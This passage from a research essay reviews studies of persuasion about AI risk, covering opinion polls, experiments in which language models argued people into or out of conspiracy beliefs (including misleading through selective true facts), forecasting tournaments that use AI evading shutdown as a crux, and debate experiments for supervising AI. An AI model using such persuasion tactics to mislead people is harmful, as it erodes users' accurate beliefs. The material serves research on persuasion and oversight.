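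The way people entered their answers also mattered. Those who used a slider changed their answers more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Those who chose from a list of ranges gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. AI Impacts treated each range as roughly its geometric mean, so the 5–25% button counted as about 11% and the 1–5% button as about 2%. If everyone had used buttons, a net one person in seven moving from the 1–5% button to the 5–25% button would have produced the whole 1.3-point rise.

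The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A commenter noticed that the argument gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts assign to extinction, while respondents started with an average of 24%. Someone at 24% who learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate. If we measure accuracy by closeness to that expert figure, this argument may have made respondents more accurate than any other did.

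AI Impacts calls the survey small and scrappy and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking. Some answers were also hard to make sense of. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

### Larger tests of AI risk messages

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether headlines about AI's existential risks reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and job losses. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment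 and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms.

This is much better evidence than the AI Impacts poll that messages about existential risk can change people's views, but the effect is small and depends on the response scale. The third experiment also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where answers rose by 0.31 points. That is about 3% of the scale's range, compared with 6% on the five-point version, and it could easily be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The question was also ambiguous, because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the problem. Respondents could become surer that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without thinking it any more likely to happen.

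Specialists may be harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Each read one of four passages. Two, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, were about the dangers of advanced AI. The third was an older warning about technology in general, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Agreement with nine statements about AI shifted slightly towards concern, but Field could not distinguish the shift from chance.

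Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that resist change. That may be right, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the study could have detected only a large effect. Field also found that experts who knew terms from AI safety research were more worried, and infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The cause could run the other way, since worried people have more reason to learn the terms. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from one fellowship programme.

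A message can also succeed without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. To learn how to mobilise the public, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans to choose the most and least compelling of 18 messages about AI. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The study did not measure what people believed afterwards. The paper recommends stories of present-day harm partly because vivid examples come easily to mind, but acknowledges that they can make such harms seem more common than they are. A campaign that works this way makes its audience less accurate about the harms it features, even if it leads to better laws.

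### Arguing for and against the same false claim

In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory explained why to a language model, which replied with evidence against the theory. Participants' belief fell by roughly one standard deviation, much more than psychologists had come to expect from corrections. This suggested that evidence could change even firmly held beliefs, but the model had argued only for the side that was probably right.

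In January 2026 Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, reported three experiments with 2,724 Americans that tested both directions. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for it or against it. A later version of the paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, added a fourth experiment with 1,272 people and newer models. These are the average changes in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100:

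| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the difference between the directions is small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all the theories were false (an automated fact-checker rated 91% of them false and 2% true), so here a change in belief can be scored for accuracy. Participants in the first experiment began with an average belief of 55%. If the theory is false, moving from 55% to 43% improves a participant's Brier score from 0.30 to 0.18, while moving from 55% to 69% worsens it to 0.48.

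The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory made them much less willing to post in its favour, but hearing the case for it had little effect on their posts. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. That may not carry over to AI risk, since worrying about AI or dismissing the danger is less embarrassing than saying that the Moon landing was faked.

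Participants did not seem to notice when the model was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them, and as containing more new information. This fits Caplan's complaint about debate audiences. A model that is free to make up evidence can always produce new points that sound good.

### How much an accuracy rule helps

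The third row of the table is the most hopeful. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its power to promote conspiracies fell by almost two-thirds, while its power to argue against them hardly changed. Part of the drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when Costello and colleagues told it to promote the theory and allowed it to invent evidence, and belief fell by 14 points.

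When the model argued for the conspiracy using only accurate claims, belief still rose by nearly 8 points. Its arguments seem to have included suggestive facts but left out the context that would have explained them. Psychologists call this paltering, and checking each claim separately won't catch it.

Advocates on both sides of the AI risk dispute can do the same. A sceptic can truthfully say that people with excellent forecasting records think extinction from AI is very unlikely. Someone who is worried can truthfully reply that the same people badly underestimated AI's progress at the Mathematical Olympiad. A listener who hears only one of these facts will probably misjudge how much weight those forecasts deserve.

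### Facts persuade, including false ones

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why the 2024 conversations worked by removing one feature at a time. In their first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, compared with 3.8 when they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. No other change made a detectable difference, including halving the length of the replies, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds and describing the exchange as a debate. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, and talking about an unrelated subject had almost none.

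The warning in *Just the Facts* may have had some influence, because the experiment could only have detected a loss of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. The two results are closer than they look, because *Just the Facts* could not rule out a reduction of up to about 6 points. A warning that reduces persuasion also doesn't necessarily help people find the truth. If it makes them discount true and false arguments equally, they will be harder to inform as well as harder to mislead.

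The largest study of what makes AI persuasive is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), which involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade people to adopt an assigned position, and the researchers then compared those people's opinions with a control group's. Political questions mostly have no correct answer, so the study measured the accuracy of the models' claims, not of people's resulting beliefs. An AI system with web access checked 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

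Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies, including telling stories and appealing to people's moral values. The most effective was to provide as much information as possible, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the study's conditions.

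Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use information. They also trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent people that reply. With the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A newer release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

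The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no link between false claims and greater persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. The errors seem to be a by-product of including as many facts as possible. Under the most persuasive combination of methods, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with about 6 claims and 16% on average. A listener would therefore hear about seven false claims instead of one, but also about 15 true ones instead of five. They might well do better on a factual quiz afterwards while also believing several new falsehoods.

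The link between facts and persuasion does not hold for every model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave seven newer models the same instruction to use information, in experiments with 19,145 people. The instruction made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but GPT models much less persuasive. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people supporting the assigned position from 17 percentage points to 13. Models change quickly, so the trade-off Hackenburg and colleagues found may be weaker or stronger in current ones.

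### Without feedback, people can't tell who is right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy directly. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

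When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they soon adjusted, and the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the unreliable one. Without that feedback, the unreliable model persuaded participants 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, a difference that Jones and colleagues do not treat as meaningful. True answers were easier to argue for only when participants were already confident in their own answers.

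People who hear arguments about AI catastrophe are like the group without feedback, and most don't know enough about the subject to be justifiably confident. If audiences knew speakers' track records on near-term predictions, this could make up for the missing feedback, but only partly, because accuracy on such predictions has so far had little connection with views on existential risk.

Even when persuasion moves people towards the truth, it may not make them better judges. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot lowered belief in false claims but did not give people lasting skill at spotting them. An audience talked out of one bad argument about AI may be just as likely to believe another.

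### What could change when someone can reply

In all the chatbot experiments, the listener heard from one advocate and had nobody else to consult. *Just the Facts* described the conversation as a debate, but it had no opponent who knew the subject either. We can roughly estimate the effect of adding one by assuming that the effects of two opposing cases cancel. In the first conspiracy experiment, the case for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and the case against lowered it by 12.1, so an audience that heard both would end up about where it began. With the models that had to use accurate claims, the same subtraction leaves the audience 6.4 points closer to the truth. By this estimate, adding an opponent protects people from being misled, but it makes them more accurate only if something also limits false claims.

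An opponent might supply that limit by exposing falsehoods. After the conversations that promoted conspiracies, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have misled them, and a second model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth, a correction did not undo what people had learned from hearing the case against their theory. We would want an opponent's reply to work this way, reversing misleading persuasion while leaving accurate persuasion in place.

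The second model was asked to correct errors and had the full transcript, including the first model's instructions. A debating opponent is trying to win and may attack true claims as well as false ones. The first model also had no chance to defend itself, and participants already knew that it had been told to mislead them. In a debate on AI, each side accuses the other of error, and the audience has to work out which accusation is right.

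Replies would probably help most against paltering, because the missing context is often a single fact that an opponent has a strong incentive to supply. They would help less against a large number of false claims. A speaker can make seven in a few minutes, and an opponent with a two-minute rebuttal can properly answer perhaps one or two. A written exchange with no time limit would reduce this problem.

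The first AI Impacts poll comes closest to testing this on AI risk itself. When people in that poll saw an argument along with unanswered counterarguments, most of those whose views shifted moved against the argument. A fair test of whether replies improve accuracy would use questions with known answers. Advocates would argue for the true side or the false side, with or without an opponent, and researchers would check whether the opponent weakened the false case more than the true one. Experiments on judged debate come closest to this design, usually by comparing two opposing advisers with one.

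## Do informed people who disagree about AI risk converge when they argue at length?

In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute twice brought together experts and skilled forecasters who disagreed about AI risk. It had them argue for weeks or months, far longer than any stage debate allows, and recorded their probability estimates.

Two groups can converge on the same wrong number. But when one group says 20% and another says 0.12%, at least one of them is probably far off. If each moved halfway toward the other's forecast, the average individual Brier score would improve by about 0.01 whether or not the catastrophe happened. The 2022 project also produced short-range forecasts whose outcomes are now known, and these test accuracy more directly.

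### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about its AI forecasts with the Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, and describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated again and submitted new forecasts. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to share arguments that persuaded others.

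Neither group persuaded the other much. After months of discussion, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

Several people doubted that the tournament had been a fair test. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant said that people posted less as the tournament went on. Another, who thought AI was underhyped, had mostly forgotten that smart people could think the opposite and was unprepared to argue with them.

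### Eight weeks on one question

The Institute designed its second project partly to answer these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that ran through April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Their recruitment began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

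Before the discussions, the sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

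These are the groups' estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 points to 19.9. Almost all of the change came from the concerned group, in which six people lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had thought more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which they might have learned from an opponent, and one gave no reason.

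The sixth participant had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover". The study's definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction, or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years. It excluded a future in which AI permanently controls a large and prosperous human population. This participant may not have become any less worried about existential catastrophe if the term includes permanent loss of control.

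Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell. There was no comparison group that followed the news but didn't argue, so we can't separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of the news during an eventful spring. Judging by the reasons people gave, the discussions had very little effect.

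The participants seem to have understood one another reasonably well. In a final survey, they listed the best arguments for each side. Both groups described the sceptics' case similarly: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. Both also said the concerned side's case included rapid progress and the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

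The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case had at least one gap. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* pointed out that it omitted the group's first argument, that survival would itself require many things to go right. The omission matters because the two sides disagreed about which outcome needs a long chain of events. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of many uncertain steps to extinction will get a low risk of extinction, and someone who does the same for survival will get a high one. The researchers also judged for themselves how similar the summaries were. Asking the concerned participants to pick out which summaries of their case a sceptic had written would have been a harder test.

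### How to score a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would think catastrophe was if the event happened. The researchers then calculated what each participant's estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the event did not happen, since the two estimates, weighted by the event's probability, must average to the participant's current one.

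Rosenberg and colleagues used two scores. The first, value of information, measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer to a question. In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%.

The score is logarithmic, so that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than one from 15% to 18%. It matches the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

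H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

In base-10 logarithms, Alice's uncertainty is now 0.217. It would be 0.257 after a yes and 0.189 after a no, for an average of 0.213 when weighted by her probabilities of 35% and 65%. The question would therefore remove about 2% of her uncertainty. It ranked among the better cruxes for the concerned group, although 2% seems very little for an event that would move her by 8 points.

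The second score, value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people can expect to be once they know the answer. The best crux by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. This is how it worked for a typical pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael:

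| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would widen the gap between them, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, while a no would narrow it. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a probability of about 22% for a yes. Weighting the gaps after a yes and after a no by their probabilities gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, a reduction of one point. On the study's logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%, which the researchers convert to 1.2 points.

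The example also shows why good cruxes are scarce. By conservation of expected evidence, neither Yael nor Blake expects to change their estimate on average. If they agreed on the chance of a yes, their expected gap would stay at 22.7 points. It shrinks only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does. The ideal crux is a question on which two people make opposite predictions but agree about what each answer would mean. People who disagree about AI risk often also disagree about what the answers would mean.

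### How much the cruxes explained

This question was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both versions the researchers asked. No other question was the most convergent for more than seven pairs. Even so, answering it would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap for the typical pair.

Some popular subjects of argument made no difference to the median person in either group. These included whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether a law would require companies to test AI before releasing it.

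For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from a rise in superforecasters' estimates of AI risk. The concerned would learn most if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, halved their estimates. The sceptics mostly didn't care what those researchers thought, so learning the answer to the question about them would widen the typical pair's disagreement by about 10%.

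One sceptic, whom the study calls Gus, said those researchers already thought so differently from him that he would have little reason to change his mind if they changed theirs. That is a sensible way to treat someone whose judgement you don't trust. But if both sides reason this way, neither can learn much from the other's conclusions, and each has to assess every argument from scratch.

Rosenberg and colleagues offer several reasons why the cruxes explained so little. Events before 2030 may be weak evidence about the seventy years after that. The sceptics' initial estimates were also so low that they could not consistently expect to revise them much. The same answer can mean different things, since someone who expects danger will imagine an alarming example of AI resisting shutdown, while a sceptic will imagine one that barely meets the definition. There may also be better questions that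 nobody thought of.

The scores are also rough. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions, and with 22 people the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish many cruxes from one another. They didn't ask what would happen if several surprising events occurred together. Ten cruxes that each close 5% of a gap might close half of it or hardly more than 5%, depending on how much they overlap.

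### What the two sides disagreed about

Near-term predictions explained little of the gap, so Rosenberg and colleagues looked at longer-term ones. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

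The sceptics expected such a long delay because some important tasks might continue to need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that robots might lag far behind software and that societies might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

The groups came closer when the question covered more than extinction. The researchers asked about a set of bad outcomes that also included the death of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. These are the median estimates that at least one of them would happen because of AI:

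| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group's final median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Their median for this wider set of outcomes was less than five times as high before 2100, and the groups nearly agreed over the full thousand years. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. A debate on whether AI "poses an existential threat" would have put the two groups on opposite sides, although they might support some of the same precautions.

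This agreement is limited. The researchers also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group put this at 32% and the sceptics at 1%, so they disagree about more than whether a few people would survive a catastrophe. A forecast for the year 3023 is also even harder to check than one for 2100.

The last explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to forecast anything.

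One reader of the Institute's summary replied that this may not reflect a difference in temperament, because predicting a break with the past requires a theory of why it will happen, while a prediction of more of the same can rest on the record. Another reader wondered whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. The study covered only AI, so we can't tell from its results. Researchers could easily test this by giving both groups a multi-step argument about something else, with a known answer.

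### What the resolved forecasts show

The tournament's short-range questions have begun to show which group understood AI better. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what later happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome reached | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
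| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The same happened in an earlier contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers were better calibrated in the contest's second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

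On climate technology, both groups instead expected too much progress. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts did so by more. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This may be part of why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

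It also gives a rough idea of whether more persuasion would have helped. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' figures for the four AI outcomes, their average Brier score would have improved from about 0.82 to 0.58, which is still much worse than saying 50% every time. On the two climate questions, adopting the experts' figures would have made them less accurate.

The Institute's summary of the results doesn't show whether the persuasion that did take place improved anyone's forecasts, because it compares types of forecaster rather than each person's forecasts before and after discussion. Scoring the first-stage and last-stage forecasts separately would show whether they became more accurate, at least for the 38 resolved questions. Even if Brier scores fell, argument might not be the reason, because news that arrived during those months could have improved the later forecasts on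 its own.

Combining forecasts did clearly improve accuracy. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. Individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change. Taking a median requires no persuasion, and it benefits from disagreement because errors in opposite directions cancel. A discussion that led everyone to make the same mistake would remove that benefit.

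### Why speed is only part of the argument

Underestimating AI progress is only limited evidence of underestimating the danger, as the collaboration's figures show. An estimate of catastrophe combines the chance that powerful AI arrives with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. The sceptics already put the first at 90%. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their 0.12% estimate of catastrophe would rise to about 0.13%. Nearly all of their disagreement with the concerned group is about what powerful AI would do, and a mathematics test provides little evidence about that.

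Faster AI progress would give sceptics more reason to raise their risk estimates if those estimates depended on slow progress than if they relied on the difficulty of killing everyone. Some sceptics thought 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction, and their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force was centuries away. They also put a 30% chance on serious harm within a thousand years. If the same developments came much sooner, much of that 30% would fall before 2100, bringing their estimate for this century close to the concerned group's 35%.

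Even people who agree about how fast the economy will grow may disagree about whether fast growth is a sign of higher or lower risk. Across both groups in the collaboration, ten participants thought that a year of 15% global economic growth by 2070 would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and the remaining four saw no effect. Growth that fast would suggest that AI had become extremely powerful, but also that people had managed to control it well enough to make it useful.

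More recent forecasts suggest that the groups' views on the pace of AI are converging. The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics.

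Panel members also rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. In a matched sample of 264 people, the average superforecaster's answer rose from 7.50 to 7.89 between the summer of 2025 and spring 2026, and the average expert's rose from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap between the groups halved in nine months. Their median dates for human-level AI in non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century, are now 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

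The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and in the direction that events had supported. Respondents had not spent eight weeks arguing with an assigned opponent. Agreement about AI's importance may not carry over to risk, because a technology can be as important as electricity without endangering anyone.

### Weak arguments or familiar ones

The failure to converge could mean that the arguments were weak, which is what one reader of the Institute's summary concluded about the case for AI risk. He wrote that if a complicated argument doesn't bring a group of smart people with good forecasting records anywhere near its conclusion, that is a very strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. He added that people who work on AI safety have more at stake, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster who moved from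 0.1% to 2% would lose very little.

The sceptics' effort supports this reading. They read the recommended material, questioned specialists and spent a median of 80 hours on the subject. But most evidence about superforecasters' skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, and their forecasts about AI have been poor. The same inference would also count against the sceptics' arguments, which failed to bring the concerned group anywhere near 0.12%, and some of that group had strong forecasting records too.

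The other reading is that participants had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. Hearing a familiar argument again should not change a rational person's estimate. This would fit the Harvard talk, where newcomers' estimates rose and those of self-described experts did not. The sceptics had already spent part of 2022 discussing AI risk in the tournament, and the concerned group included people who worked on the subject.

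Familiarity explains the 2022 result less well. If Alexander was right that many participants had barely met the arguments, they should have changed their estimates most then, but they changed them little. It would be a convenient coincidence if the first project was too shallow and the second came too late. Familiarity also explains only why people stop changing their estimates, not why those estimates remain so far apart. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's current estimates cannot go on disagreeing. The sceptics and the concerned knew each other's estimates, so either they were not fully rational or they started from different assumptions about how the world changes and how far to trust a long argument.

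The second possibility seems likely to account for much of the gap. It suggests a narrower weakness in argument, which is that a multi-step case for danger cannot do much to persuade someone who gives such cases little weight, however sound the steps are. To separate this from familiarity, researchers could recruit skilled forecasters who have never studied AI risk, randomly assign half to eight weeks of argument, and compare the two groups.

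Scientists in other fields also seldom abandon their positions after working with opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in such projects said they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those collaborators can run experiments together to see who was right, whereas the forecasters could not produce new evidence about 2100 and could only exchange arguments.

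New evidence could bring the sceptics and the concerned participants closer, though perhaps not into agreement. If METR or a similar group found that AI could replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If nobody had found this by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%.

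## Do judges reach the right answer more often after a debate?

Researchers who study judged debate use questions whose answers they already know, so they can mark every change of mind as right or wrong. This makes their experiments the most direct test of whether debate improves accuracy. When the sceptical and concerned forecasters failed to converge, by contrast, nobody could say which group should have changed its views.

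In a typical experiment, researchers choose a question with two plausible answers, only one of them correct. A judge picks an answer and says how confident they are. The researchers then assign each of two debaters a different answer to defend, regardless of what the debaters believe. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's, then respond to each other in later rounds. In some versions, the judge can question them. After about three rounds, the judge picks an answer again and says how confident they are now. Some researchers skip the first judgment and instead have a separate group answer the question without seeing a debate.

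The debaters are usually well matched, often two copies of the same AI model. A judge who responded only to style would therefore be right about half the time. If judges do better than that, and better than they did before the debate, the debater with the true answer probably had an advantage. Irving and two colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, expected this advantage because they thought it was harder to lie than to refute a lie.

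Studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is right half the time, and the judge has to decide whether to accept it.

### Stories the judge could not read

The early experiments used QuALITY, the set of questions about long texts on which the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers about science-fiction stories and to pick out short supporting passages. Online workers then had 90 seconds with each story to choose between two answers. The paper gives separate figures for about half of the questions. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages added,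 and 71.7% with both the passages and the arguments. The passages seem to have helped, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Workers were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although the arguments for wrong answers were about as long as those for right ones.

These writers never answered each other, so the experiment left out much of what makes a debate useful. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and gave 16 carefully chosen judges up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and the passages, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and rebuttals. That difference could easily be due to chance. The arguments also made judges confidently wrong more often, but this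 effect disappeared when the researchers changed the rewards so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result from debates in which the judge couldn't read the story. Most participants were experienced student debaters. The debaters had read the story and could reveal short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy months after the debates had begun, when the mix of participants had changed.

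When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 was less convincing than people when arguing for the wrong answer as a consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 did this, compared with 60% when a person did.

A few months later, newer AI debaters did better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story from the judges and let the debaters use verified quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. People who can read the whole story are right about 89% of the time. The judges were not typical members of the public, because Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with one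 another and gave the best explanations.

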